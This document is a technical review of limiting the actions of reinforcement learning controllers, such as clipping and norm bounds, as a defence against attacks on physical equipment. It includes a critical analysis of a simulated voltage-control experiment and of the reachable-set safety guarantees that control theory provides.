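# Limiting the actions of reinforcement learning controllers as a defence against attack

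## How learned controllers are attacked and how their actions can be limited

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Engineers use this method to build controllers that send commands to the motors, valves or batteries of physical equipment such as drones, robots and parts of the electricity grid. Anyone who can alter those commands, or the measurements they are based on, may be able to push the equipment into a dangerous state. One defence is to limit the size of the commands. Software or hardware between the controller and the equipment replaces any command that is too large with a smaller one. This takes one line of code, but whether it protects the equipment depends mostly on where that code runs and who can edit it.

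### The control loop

Sensors measure the equipment, and the controller receives the measurements as its observation. The controller's policy, a trained function, turns the observation into an action, a vector of commands with one number for each command channel. Actuators, such as motors and valves, carry out the commands, the physical state changes, and the sensors measure again. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) study a simulated drone that works this way. Its controller takes in the drone's position, orientation and velocity and issues four commands: pitch, roll, thrust, and a gain that scales overall speed.

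Control engineers write the loop as equations. In the linear version that Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, use, the state x at the next time step is

x[k+1] = A x[k] + B ũ[k] + noise

The matrix A describes how the state evolves on its own, and B describes how commands change it. The controller computes a command u, and the actuators carry out ũ. The two are equal in normal operation, but under attack ũ = u + δ, where δ is what the attacker added. The reading that reaches the controller can differ from the true measurement in the same way.

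*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective for training a policy as maximising the expected value of Σ γᵗRₜ, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. The drone receives more reward as it nears its next waypoint and less when it is unstable or its commands change abruptly.

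That objective does not forbid any action. A designer can subtract reward each time the system leaves its permitted limits (a constraint violation), for example when the drone flies out of its allowed volume or tilts past a safe angle. This penalty discourages violations during training but does not prevent them. A policy that almost never violates its constraints under training conditions may do so often once an attacker controls part of its input or output.

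### Where an attacker can enter

*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021) identifies eight points where the control loop can be attacked, from the sensors to the workstation that configures the controller. Attacks on sensor readings are the best studied for learned controllers. In an observation attack, the attacker injects false sensor data or physically disturbs the sensor, for example by using loudspeakers to disrupt a drone's gyroscope. The policy then chooses an action that would be reasonable if the readings were correct. Wu and colleagues find that most published attacks on deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, tamper with observations or other parts of the state, and that fewer target actions.

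Attackers can also target the policy itself. An attacker with access to the stored network can change its weights, and one with access to the data can corrupt the controller before it is switched on. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues demonstrated the second attack on two conventional controller designs that do not use reinforcement learning. They poisoned operational data so that a chosen outside signal, such as a particular driving manoeuvre, would trigger dangerous behaviour. In their adaptive cruise control scenario, the car crashed every time with the backdoor and never without it.

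Action attacks come later in the loop and change the commands the policy has produced. Those commands sit in writable memory until the actuator reads them, and malware can overwrite them there. The policy and any check on its inputs still look normal. Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, did something similar with a conventional controller. It took over the industrial computer that ran the centrifuge motors and ordered speeds well above and below the intended range, while reporting normal operation to the control room.

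Attackers can also interfere with commands on the wire to the actuator. Many actuators are controlled by the width of electrical pulses, and in *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators*, Dayanıklı, Sinha and colleagues (2022) altered those pulses with electromagnetic interference. They could block every actuator they tested, and they took control of servo motors from two manufacturers. A limit on commands does not protect against blocking, because a command that never arrives cannot exceed the limit.

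### Where the limit has to sit

Let u be the controller's action, δ the change an attacker adds to it, and S the operation that limits actions to a permitted set. If the limit is applied after the tampering, the equipment receives S(u + δ), which is in the permitted set whatever δ is. If the limit is applied before the tampering, the equipment receives S(u) + δ, which can be anything.

Limits on a controller's commands can fail if an attacker changes the commands after the software checks them. The control software of RAVEN II, a research platform for remote surgery, compared each motor command with preset thresholds before passing it to the interface boards that drive the motors. For *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues wrote malware that changed the commands after this check but before they reached the boards, so the software never compared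 the altered commands with the thresholds. The malware needed no administrator privileges and could make the robot's arms jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds.

A limit right next to the actuator protects against the most kinds of attack. It acts after false readings, a corrupted policy or overwritten commands have had their effect, so it bounds the size of the resulting command in each case. A policy that reacts to a false reading can still steer the wrong way at full permitted strength, and catching that requires a safety filter that checks the command against the estimated state. If an attacker interferes with the final wire to the actuator, only a limit inside the actuator still works, either in its electronics or as a mechanical stop. Cardenas lists physical constraints on actuators among the defences for such systems and says they are meant to restrict how fast an intruder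 can change the system's operation. That description fits a cap on the change from one command to the next at least as well as a cap on the command itself.

A limit's position alone does not make it secure, because an attacker who can rewrite the limit does not need to get round it. Safety equipment has traditionally guarded against accidents, but attackers have also reconfigured it. According to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), in June and August 2017 the Triton malware struck the safety controllers that shut processes down in an emergency at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The US government's analysis, ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), describes how the malware changed the controllers' firmware in memory. A physical key on the device prevents reprogramming unless it is turned to the "program" position, and a limit needs this kind of guard. But operators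 sometimes have to turn the key, and once the implant was in place it responded to the attacker's messages whatever position the key was in.

Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that an attacker cannot alter their defence, a learned monitor that corrects commands on their way to the motors, because it is stored in read-only memory. That is plausible for a component that never changes after training, but an attacker could still defeat the monitor by tampering with its output before it reaches the motors. A fixed range check is easier to protect because it is small enough to build into simple hardware. In the Stuxnet attack, a speed limit programmed into the centrifuges' control computer would have been compromised along with the computer. A limit inside the motor drives, with settings that the computer could not rewrite, would probably have blocked speeds outside the permitted range.

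### Clipping to a range and projecting onto a ball

The simplest limit treats each command separately. Clipping replaces any command outside its permitted range [mᵢ, Mᵢ] with the nearest end of that range:

clip(aᵢ) = min(max(aᵢ, mᵢ), Mᵢ)

With two commands the permitted set is a rectangle, and with more it is a box. The alternative is to cap the length of the whole action vector. Its Euclidean length, or L2 norm, is ‖a‖₂ = √(a₁² + … + aₙ²), and the vectors no longer than r form a ball of radius r. Projection onto the ball leaves a short vector alone and shrinks a long one until it fits:

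P(a) = a if ‖a‖₂ ≤ r, and P(a) = r·a/‖a‖₂ otherwise

Clipping the action (3, 1) to a range of [−1, 1] for each command cuts the 3 to 1 and leaves the second command unchanged, giving (1, 1). Projecting the same action onto a ball of radius 1 divides both commands by the vector's length, √10 or about 3.16, giving about (0.95, 0.32). Projection keeps the three-to-one ratio between the commands, while clipping makes them equal and so changes the vector's angle from the first axis from about 18 degrees to 45.

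Projection keeps the command's direction, which usually helps when a sound policy issues an oversized command but can do harm under attack. Suppose the policy issues (0.2, 0.9) and an attacker who controls only the first channel changes it to (100, 0.9). Clipping returns (1, 0.9), so the second actuator still gets its proper command. Projection returns roughly (1, 0.009), so the attacker has almost eliminated the second actuator's command by inflating the first.

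The two shapes also differ in the worst they allow. Suppose that the quantity of concern, say the voltage at one point in a grid, responds to the action as a weighted sum c·a = c₁a₁ + … + cₙaₙ. If clipping confines every command to [−b, b], the most damaging action pushes each one to whichever end of its range has the same sign as its weight. The total is

b(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|) = b‖c‖₁

which is the bound times the L1 norm of c, the sum of the absolute values. Under the ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that c·a can never exceed ‖c‖₂‖a‖₂. The worst case is therefore r‖c‖₂, and the attacker reaches it by pointing the action along c.

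With c = (4, 3) and both bounds equal to 1, the box allows an effect of 7, from the action (1, 1), and the ball allows 5, from (0.8, 0.6). The gap widens with the number of actuators. For 100 actuators with weights of 1 each, the box allows an effect of 100 and the ball allows 10, because the ball makes the attacker split one bound among all the actuators. When only one actuator matters, both limits allow the same effect.

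The comparison slightly favours the ball, because a ball of radius 1 fits inside the box and so also rules out combinations of actuator movements that the untampered policy may need. A ball large enough to contain the whole box has a radius of √n, and its worst case is never better than the box's. For c = (4, 3), the worst cases are about 7.07 for the ball and 7 for the box. The ball helps when normal operation seldom requires every actuator to move hard at once.

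Practical considerations mostly favour the box. A ball constraint sums the squares of quantities that may have different units, such as kilowatts and transformer tap positions, so someone has to choose a scale for each. Enforcing it also requires a component that sees the whole action vector. This component is generally central, which leaves the wires from it to the devices exposed. Clipping to a box handles one number at a time, so it can be done inside each actuator, after the signal has passed through all the exposed wiring.

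Both worst cases describe a single time step. A small permitted action, repeated in the same direction for an hour, can change a system's state a great deal. Engineers study this build-up using reachable sets, which are the states that the system can reach through some sequence of permitted actions.

### A bound on the action and a bound on the attacker

Either shape of bound can apply to the action that reaches the equipment or to δ, the attacker's change to a command or a reading. The two bounds are written in similar notation, and Kumar and Ravikumar (2024), in *Deep RL-based Volt-VAR Control and Attack Resiliency for DER-integrated Distribution Grids*, present one of each as part of the same defence. A defender who controls the last component before the actuator can enforce the bound on the action. Writing ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε does not limit δ, because an attacker who can overwrite a number in memory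 can write any number there.

In most studies ε is an attack budget, the largest change that the researchers allow their attacker to make. Salehi and Pattabiraman let their attacker add between −4 and 4 to the pitch command and between −15 and 15 to the gain. *BadWAM* (2026), which attacks robot controllers through their camera images, caps the change to each input value. Under that cap, one controller's success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%. A budget need not be a norm. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two common models. In the first, the attacker's action replaces the policy's with a fixed probability, and in the second, the equipment receives a blend of the two actions. All of these budgets describe the strength of the attack that the researchers tried, rather than a property of the robot or drone.

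A defender can partly limit an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because that attacker has to keep the system's behaviour close enough to normal that no alarm sounds. Anand and colleagues define a stealthy attack as one that keeps a detector's score at or below its threshold, and the defender sets that threshold. This limit works only while the attacker cares about detection, and an attacker who can do the damage in a few seconds may not.

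An enforced bound on the action also bounds the effective change an attacker can make. If the range is [−1, 1] and the policy outputs 0.9, an attacker can lower the command to −1, a change of 1.9, and can never shift any in-range command by more than 2. The reverse does not hold, because a cap of 0.5 on δ still lets 0.9 become 1.4. When the cap on δ is so small that u + δ stays inside the permitted range, clipping never acts, so a good result in such a test does not show whether clipping helps.

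### Other meanings of clipping

"Clipping" has two further uses in reinforcement learning. One is in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular training algorithm. At each update, PPO computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It clips this ratio to a narrow interval around 1, often 0.8 to 1.2, to keep any single update from changing the policy too much. This happens only during training and does not limit the size of actions, so the trained policy can still output a very large one. *Adaptive PPO With Multi-Armed Bandit Clipping and Meta-Control* (Massaoudi and Davis, 2025), on power grids under adversarial attack, has a title that is easy to mistake for work on action limits.

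The other use is harder to separate because the formula is the same. Gymnasium, a software library of simulated training environments, includes a component that clips every action to the environment's range. In its documentation's example, for a simulated hopping robot, the action (5, −2, 0) becomes (1, −1, 0). Such clipping is needed because policies usually draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, while real equipment has both, as Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021) point out in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats the clip as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm can proceed as though any action were allowed. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) also uses the fact that actions will be clipped to make training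 less noisy.

Routine clipping normally allows the full range that the equipment accepts, so it restricts an attacker very little. A defensive limit has to be tighter, or has to block commands that the equipment would accept but cannot safely carry out. Some designers build the range into the policy instead of clipping its output. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) discusses two ways to do this. The policy can pass its output through the tanh function, which maps any number into the interval from −1 to 1, or draw actions from a Beta distribution, which is bounded at both ends. Both are sound choices for training, but neither limits commands that an attacker changes after the policy has issued them.

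In a simulated attack, a clipping component such as Gymnasium's limits the attacked action only if the experimenter adds the perturbation δ before the action reaches that component. In that case, the simulated system has an action limit, even if nobody meant it as a defence.

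## A direct test on a simulated voltage controller

A five-page conference paper by Kumar and Ravikumar appears to be the only published test of clipping as a defence for a learned controller whose commands an attacker has altered. Their controller regulates voltage on a small simulated electricity network. Tampering with its commands raised the number of voltage violations in a day from 11 to 840, and clipping the commands reduced the number to 0. Since there were 11 violations even without an attack, clipping must have done something besides cancelling the attack. It most likely replaced many of the controller's decisions with settings that happened to suit that day.

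### Keeping voltage inside its band

Electricity travels from a substation to homes and businesses along lines called feeders. Voltage drops along the way, and it drops more when people use more power. Solar panels and other local generators raise it. Engineers usually express voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value, so 0.95 per unit on a 120-volt circuit is 114 volts. The American standard ANSI C84.1 sets a normal service range of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, and a reading outside that range is a constraint violation.

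Volt-VAR control keeps voltage readings in the band by adjusting equipment along the feeder. VAR stands for volt-ampere reactive, the unit of reactive power, which flows back and forth between the supply and devices such as motors without doing net work. It still requires extra current, which increases the voltage drop. Capacitors raise the voltage around them by supplying reactive power locally. Voltage regulators are transformers with an adjustable ratio, which a motor changes by moving a contact between tap positions.

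The regulators that Gao and Yu (2022), in *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment*, describe have 33 tap positions, which span ratios from 0.9 to 1.1 in steps of 5/8 of a percent. If the positions run from 0 at the bottom to 32 at the top, and losses in the line are left out, position k gives

V_out = (0.9 + 0.00625k) V_in

Position 16 leaves the voltage unchanged. A capacitor is either on or off. Its reactive output is q = h·M·V², where h is 1 for on and 0 for off, M is its output at rated voltage, and V is the voltage in per unit. Because output varies with the square of the voltage, a capacitor at 0.9 per unit delivers only 81% of its rated output, so it helps least when the voltage is lowest.

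Utilities have traditionally run these devices on fixed rules and local measurements. In Gao and Yu's version of a standard 13-bus feeder, for example, a capacitor switches on below 118 volts and off above 122. A learned controller can coordinate all the devices at once. In their benchmark, two reinforcement learning algorithms began to outperform the default rules after about 500 training steps.

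### The feeder and the agent

Kumar and Ravikumar simulated the IEEE 13-bus feeder, a small test network (buses are the points where lines, loads and equipment connect). They used OpenDSS, a program that calculates the voltages and power flows in a distribution network. Their agent controls one battery, two capacitors and three regulators, and takes one action an hour for 24 hours.

They trained the agent with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an algorithm that uses two neural networks. The actor is the policy. It takes in voltages and power flows and outputs a probability distribution from which the algorithm draws an action. The critic estimates V(s), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards. After each action, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic had predicted:

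r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which Kumar and Ravikumar set to 0.9. A positive result means the action turned out better than expected, so the algorithm makes that action more probable in that state. It makes the action less probable after a negative result. Both networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

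The reward is the negative of three penalties:

R = −f_volt − f_ctrl − f_power

The first penalty is for voltages outside the band, the second for control effort and the third for the share of power lost in the network. A perfect score would be zero. Kumar and Ravikumar took this reward from PowerGym, an open-source training environment for volt-VAR control that Fan, Lee and Wang (2021) introduced in *PowerGym*. PowerGym's own 13-bus system has the same six devices and 24 hourly steps as the 2024 experiment, and Kumar (2025) says in *Scaling Smart Grids with Transfer Learning and DRL* that a later study on this feeder ran in PowerGym. The 2024 experiment therefore very probably ran there too. If so, PowerGym's numbering of the device settings determines what the clipping limits mean.

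### The attack and the defence

Kumar and Ravikumar assume an attacker who has already got past ordinary IT security and can read the weights of both networks. The attacker leaves those weights alone and changes only the action vector, adding a perturbation δ to the policy's action a. They write the attacker's goal as

max over δ of E[R(π(a + δ, s))]

where E denotes the expected value. Taken literally, this attacker is helping. The reward is highest when voltages are in the band and losses are low, so maximising it would improve the feeder's operation, and an attacker who wanted to do harm would minimise it. The reported attacks did a great deal of harm, so the formula probably does not match the code that produced them. Kumar and Ravikumar do not describe how they calculated δ or how large it was, which means that nobody can repeat the attack from the paper or judge how close it came to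 the worst possible one.

They also call the attack stealthy and propose a detector for actions that break operating limits, but they report no detection rates. An attack that pushes hundreds of voltage readings outside the legal band would be easy to notice and would not count as stealthy under Anand and colleagues' definition.

The defence has two parts. One is an L2-norm bound on the attacker's change:

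‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The other is clipping:

a′ = clip(a + δ, a_min, a_max)

Kumar and Ravikumar apply the clip after the perturbation, as the defence requires, but they don't specify which hardware would do the clipping on a real feeder.

They set ε to the largest magnitude they found in the action vector. Even if a defender could enforce such a bound, it would be far too loose to help. If no action is longer than ε, the attacker can always choose δ = −a, which turns the whole action into zeros, or δ = a, which doubles every command. A useful bound would have to be well below the size of a normal action, so any protection in the experiment must have come from the clip.

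For the clip, Kumar and Ravikumar tried different limits repeatedly and settled on a_min = 10 and a_max = 20. They measured success as the percentage fall in violations:

P = 100 × (violations under attack − violations after mitigation) / violations under attack

### The violation counts

Kumar and Ravikumar counted violations across the feeder over the 24 hours. They attacked each type of device separately and then all six devices together. For runs with clipping, they reported a violation count only for the combined attack.

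| Condition | Violations without clipping | Violations with clipping to [10, 20] |
|---|---|---|
| No trained agent | 472 | Not reported |
| Trained agent, no attack | 11 | Not reported |
| Attack on the capacitors | 49 | Not reported |
| Attack on the regulators | 81 | Not reported |
| Attack on the battery | 345 | Not reported |
| Attack on all devices | 840 | 0 |

With clipping, P is 100%, which Kumar and Ravikumar describe as mitigating all voltage violations. P does not include the agent's performance without an attack. A defence that restored the unattacked agent's performance would leave 11 violations and score 98.7%, so any higher score means the defended system did better under attack than the original did without one.

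The figure of 840 is probably the highest count possible. It equals 35 × 24, the total if the simulation checked 35 points on the feeder every hour and found all of them outside the band every time. Thirty-five is plausible because a bus can carry up to three phases, each with its own voltage. Kumar and Ravikumar also say that all the bus voltages fell below 0.95 in this attack. If so, the trained agent left about 1% of readings outside the band, and the battery attack put about 41% there. The count doesn't measure how far the voltages fell, since a reading of 0.949 and a reading of 0.80 each add one to the total.

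The combined attack added 829 violations to the agent's usual 11, almost twice the total of 442 that the capacitor, regulator and battery attacks added separately (38, 70 and 334). A threshold can produce this effect, because three small voltage drops might each leave a reading inside the band but together push it out.

The starting figure of 472 is harder to interpret. Kumar and Ravikumar describe it as the result without the trained algorithm, but do not say what controlled the devices instead. More than half of all readings would be outside the band, which is poor for a feeder with three working regulators. Gao and Yu compared their agents with the feeder's default control rules. The same comparison here would have shown whether the learned controller was better than the equipment it might replace.

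### What 10 and 20 mean for each device

Kumar and Ravikumar give a single pair of limits for the action vector, but the devices use different scales. In PowerGym, a capacitor takes the value 0 or 1 and a regulator takes a tap position from 0 to 32. The battery takes either a whole number from 0 to 32 or any number from −1 to 1. In the second version, −1 means charging at full power and 1 means discharging at full power, as Sun, Haque and colleagues (2024) explain for their own PowerGym-based system in *A Reinforcement Learning Engine with Reduced Action and State Space*. If the battery's 33 whole-number settings are spaced evenly between those two extremes, the limits mean the following.

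| Device | Setting 0 | Setting 10 | Setting 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Ratio 0.9 | Ratio 0.9625 | Ratio 1.025 |
| Battery, 33 settings | Full charging | Charging at 37.5% | Discharging at 25% |
| Battery, −1 to 1 | Idle | Outside the scale | Outside the scale |
| Capacitor | Off | Outside the scale | Outside the scale |

The range as written makes no sense for the capacitors, because clipping turns both 0 and 1 into 10, which is not a capacitor setting. The simulator might treat any nonzero number as "on", and clipping would then keep both capacitors on all day. Kumar and Ravikumar might also have clipped only the regulators and the battery, or rescaled all the commands first. A battery with the continuous scale would have the same problem, because every command would become 10, which the simulator might then reduce to 1, for full discharge. These would all be different experiments,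 and it is unclear from the published description which one they ran.

The range makes the most sense for the regulators. With 1.0 per unit coming in, tap positions 8 to 24 give an output between 0.95 and 1.05, which is the legal band, and positions 10 to 20 fall inside that. If little voltage is lost along the lines, any command in the clipped range will keep the feeder's voltage legal, whether it comes from the agent or an attacker.

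PowerGym's numbering also shows how loose the norm bound is. An action with both capacitors on and the other four devices at position 16 has a length of √(1² + 1² + 4 × 16²), or about 32. If the agent ever issues such an action, ε is at least 32. The attacker can then move any one regulator from one end of its scale to the other without exceeding the bound. Switching both capacitors changes the action by only √2, about 1.4, so the bound hardly restricts them.

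The regulator attack looks weak for the same reason. The 13-bus feeder's three regulators sit near the substation, one on each phase. An attacker who held all three at position 0 would cut the voltage for nearly everything downstream to about 0.9, and should cause close to the maximum of 840 violations without touching another device. The reported attack caused 81. Unless the commands had some other scale, it was far weaker than it could have been, and a defence that stops it has not been tested against a strong attack.

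### Fewer violations than with no attack

With clipping, the feeder had 0 violations, whereas merely removing the attacker's influence should have returned it to about 11. Clipping cannot recover the agent's original decision because it receives only the sum a + δ. If the attack drives every command below 10, the clip returns 10 for every device at every hour, and the feeder spends the whole day on one fixed setting that neither the agent nor the attacker can influence. If the attack leaves a command between 10 and 20, the clip passes it on with the tampering intact. The result shows that the settings the feeder received caused no violations on this day and worked better than the agent's own.

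Kumar and Ravikumar also report that the clipped agent earned a better reward than the original trained agent, which they take as a sign of greater robustness. They do not make clear whether the clipped agent was under attack in that comparison. Either way, holding the devices at fixed settings could produce the same improvement. Sun and colleagues' system uses the same three-part reward, and its control penalty grows whenever a capacitor switches or a regulator changes tap. A clip that prevents these changes removes that part of the penalty, so the reward can rise even if the feeder has stopped responding to its load.

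The agent could probably have done better than 11 violations, too. Kumar, Mantha and Ravikumar (2024) later tuned an actor-critic agent more systematically on the same feeder and reported a 21% improvement in its decisions (*Bayesian Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Volt-Var Control*). Sun and colleagues compared A2C with PPO on a nine-bus network and found that PPO earned better rewards with fewer oscillations. An agent with room for improvement is easy to beat, so a reasonable fixed setting could have outperformed this one.

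Clipping can still be a good defence. If every combination of settings in the range keeps every reading legal, no action attack upstream of the clip can cause a violation, and the learned controller can still help reduce power losses and wear on the equipment. But one range may not be safe under every load. Suppose that on a cold evening the voltage falls by 0.08 per unit between the regulators and the end of the feeder. Keeping the last customer at 0.95 requires at least 1.03 at the regulators, which means tap position 21 or higher. With the clip at 20, the regulators reach only 1.025 and the last customer gets 0.945, so the defence causes a violation with no attacker present. Tight limits generally reduce clean performance, meaning how well the controller works when nobody is attacking.

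### The missing comparisons

The most informative missing run, and the simplest, is the same agent with the same clip and no attack. If that run also gave 0 violations, the limits would have improved the controller regardless of the attack. If it gave, say, 50, the clip would be hurting normal operation, and the 0 violations under attack would have been luck.

Another useful run would remove the agent and hold the devices at a constant setting. With the battery idle, each of the three regulators can take 11 positions in the clipped range and each of the two capacitors can be on or off, which gives 11³ × 4 = 5,324 fixed settings. Testing each for a full day takes about 128,000 simulated hours. Kumar reports 20,000 training iterations in 313 seconds on the larger 123-bus feeder. If one iteration is one simulated hour, the search would take a little over half an hour at that speed. If any fixed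 setting keeps the feeder's voltages within limits all day, the day is too easy to show that a learned controller is needed, let alone that clipping protects one.

Kumar and Ravikumar also did not report a re-optimised attack, meaning one designed against the system with its defence in place. They write down a version of the attacker's goal that includes the clip, again with the reward maximised, but give no separate results for it. An attacker who knows the limits would look for the most harmful commands between 10 and 20. Voltage rises with the tap position and with the battery's discharge, so the obvious candidates are everything at 10 and everything at 20, which two more runs would have covered. At position 10 the regulators put out 0.9625, which leaves only 0.0125 for losses along the lines before the far end drops below 0.95. At position 20 the output is 0.025 below the upper limit,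 and local generation could use up that margin.

The limits also need testing on days that played no part in choosing them. Kumar and Ravikumar apparently used the same 24 hours to adjust the range and to measure how well it worked, so some of the success may come from fitting the limits to that day. A single day also cannot include both a summer afternoon with little demand and a winter evening with a lot, and those are the conditions most likely to need settings outside a narrow range. The data for a fairer test already existed. Fan and colleagues tested their agents on load profiles kept out of training, and repeated the tests with ten random seeds. Gao and Yu's dataset covers 27,649 half-hours of load, about 576 days, based on smart-meter readings from London.

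Larger feeders would be an even harder test. Gao and Yu's 13-bus feeder has 9 loads, while their 8500-bus feeder has 1,177 loads, 12 tap changers and 10 capacitors. A long feeder may have several regulators in series, and their effects multiply, so a range that is safe for each device separately may be unsafe for the feeder. Two regulators at position 10, each within its limits, would together reduce the voltage to 0.9625², or about 0.926, which is outside the band.

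### Later work

The same researchers do not appear to have tested the defence again. On the conference poster for the 2024 paper, Kumar and Ravikumar repeat the 100% figure and say the next step is a more interpretable controller. The abstract of their Bayesian optimisation paper mentions neither attacks nor clipping. The poster by Kumar and colleagues cites the attack study, but its results concern training and reward. In *Transfer Learning Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-Var Control in Smart Grids*, Kumar and Ravikumar (2025) reused a policy from the 123-bus feeder on the 13-bus feeder, which cut training time by 98%. That project used both feeders, so it could have tested whether limits chosen on one still work on the other, but its abstract and poster report no such test.

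Kumar's publication list, *Research*, which runs to 2026, includes another paper on volt-VAR control. That paper presents a physics-based method and is under review at a journal. Its title refers to grid resilience, but no title on the list suggests a new test of clipping.

*Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* also describes attacks on learned voltage controllers. Its simulated 14-bus microgrid is a small network running independently of the main grid, in which several learning agents control six generating or storage units. The controllers worked well without an attack, but false measurements and altered voltage commands at the actuators each disrupted the agents' coordination and led to instability. Clipping might contain the altered commands, but a 24-step simulation like Kumar and Ravikumar's could not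 show whether it would prevent the instability, because OpenDSS, used in this way, calculates only the settled voltages for each hour, and instability develops in between. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) propose a different defence, adversarial training, which prepares the policy for attacks without changing its range of actions.

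## What control theory guarantees when actions are limited

Kumar and Ravikumar tested their clip against one attack on one day. Control theory can cover every attack that acts through the permitted actions, by showing that no sequence of those actions can bring the equipment into a dangerous state. This guarantee holds whether the controller is a neural network or a simple rule, but it requires an accurate model of the equipment, and the equipment has to be stable when left alone.

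### Why the attacker's method doesn't matter

Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues (2020), in *DARIA*, call a system secure if no sequence of actions within the actuators' limits, however long, can take it into a dangerous state. They give the example of a valve that lets up to 470 litres of water per second into a tank. If an attacker could make the tank overflow with this valve, but not with one that lets in at most 330 litres per second, fitting the smaller valve makes the tank secure.

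Many earlier studies tested particular attacks, such as adding a constant to a signal, delaying it or replaying old data. A defence that works against those attacks may fail against others. The definition in *DARIA* covers any values the attacker might choose at any time. It also covers any point of entry, as long as the limit is applied after the tampering.

The simplest case has one state and one command:

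x[k+1] = 0.9x[k] + u[k], with |u[k]| ≤ ū

Suppose x is how much warmer a room is than the air outside. The room loses a tenth of the difference at each step, and u is the heating or cooling. An attacker who starts at x = 0 and heats at full strength gets to ū after one step, 1.9ū after two and 2.71ū after three. After k steps the state is

x[k] = ū(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹) = 10ū(1 − 0.9ᵏ)

No other sequence moves the state further in k steps, because each action already contributes as much as it can. The state approaches 10ū but never passes it, and cooling gives the same result in the other direction. The reachable set therefore extends from −10ū to 10ū. If the danger starts at x = 5, then ū has to be below 0.5. With ū = 1 the attacker pushes the state past 5 on the seventh step, and with ū = 0.6 on the eighteenth. With ū = 0.49 the state stays below 4.9 however long the attack lasts.

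### Enclosing the reachable set in an ellipsoid

With several states and actuators, the reachable set usually has a complicated shape that is impractical to compute exactly. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) encloses it in an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous state, neither does the reachable set.

Their model is linear:

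x[k+1] = A x[k] + B u[k], with uᵢ² ≤ γᵢ for each of the m actuators

Here γᵢ is the square of the limit on actuator i, so a limit of 2 gives γᵢ = 4. The state starts at zero, the normal operating point. The ellipsoid is the set of states x where V(x) = xᵀPx is at most m. V is a weighted squared distance from the normal operating point, and the matrix P sets the weights, which determine the ellipsoid's shape.

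To prove that the state never leaves the ellipsoid, Kafash and colleagues look for a P and a number λ between 0 and 1 such that, for every state x and action u,

V(Ax + Bu) ≤ λV(x) + (1 − λ)(u₁²/γ₁ + … + u_m²/γ_m)

Within the limits, each fraction is at most 1, so the last bracket is at most m. The right-hand side is then no larger than a weighted average of V(x) and m. So if V is at most m at one step, it is at most m at the next. Since V starts at zero, it never exceeds m.

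That inequality has to hold for infinitely many combinations of x and u, but one matrix test is enough to check them all. Both sides are quadratic, so moving everything to one side gives an expression of the form vᵀMv, where v is x and u stacked into one vector. With a semicolon separating the two rows of blocks, the matrix is

M = [ λP − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB ; −BᵀPA, (1 − λ)R − BᵀPB ]

R is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/γᵢ. The inequality holds for every x and u exactly when M is positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀMv is never negative for any vector v. For a fixed λ, the entries of M are linear in P, so standard software can search efficiently for a P that makes M positive semidefinite. Kafash and colleagues minimise −log det P to get the ellipsoid with the smallest volume, and repeat the search for many values of λ.

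In the room example, λ = 0.9 gives P = 0.01/ū², so the condition V(x) ≤ 1 becomes |x| ≤ 10ū, which is exactly the reachable set. With λ = 0.95, the condition becomes |x| ≤ 11.6ū, a valid but looser bound.

Kafash and colleagues adapted this argument from an earlier result for a cap on the Euclidean length of the whole action. Under that cap, V never exceeds 1, whereas with separate limits the bound is m, the number of actuators. If the cap and each separate limit are both ū, the same P works in both cases, but the ellipsoid for separate limits is √m times as wide, or twice as wide with four actuators. Part of this gap is real, because the box of actions that separate limits allow contains the ball that the cap allows, and the extra actions can do more damage.

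The proof for separate limits is also somewhat conservative, because it uses only the fact that the fractions add up to at most m, which is true of some forbidden actions too. With two actuators, for example, the ellipsoid allows for an attacker who drives one of them to 1.41 times its limit while the other stays at zero.

### Finding the loosest safe limits

Setting every limit to zero would keep attackers out of danger zones, but it would also make the controller useless. Kafash and colleagues therefore look for the loosest limits that they can prove safe. They describe danger with inequalities of the form c·x ≥ b, where c·x is a quantity such as the pressure in a vessel and b is the value at which it becomes dangerous. The largest value of c·x anywhere in the ellipsoid is √(m cᵀP⁻¹c), so the ellipsoid reaches no further than the danger line if

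cᵀP⁻¹c ≤ b²/m

This condition is linear in the inverse, Y = P⁻¹, but not in P. Kafash and colleagues rewrite the matrix test in terms of Y as well, so the software can search for the ellipsoid and the limits together. It minimises the sum of 1/γᵢ over all actuators and keeps each new limit at or below the physical one. For the room, Y = 100ū² and b = 5, so the condition gives ū ≤ 0.5, as before.

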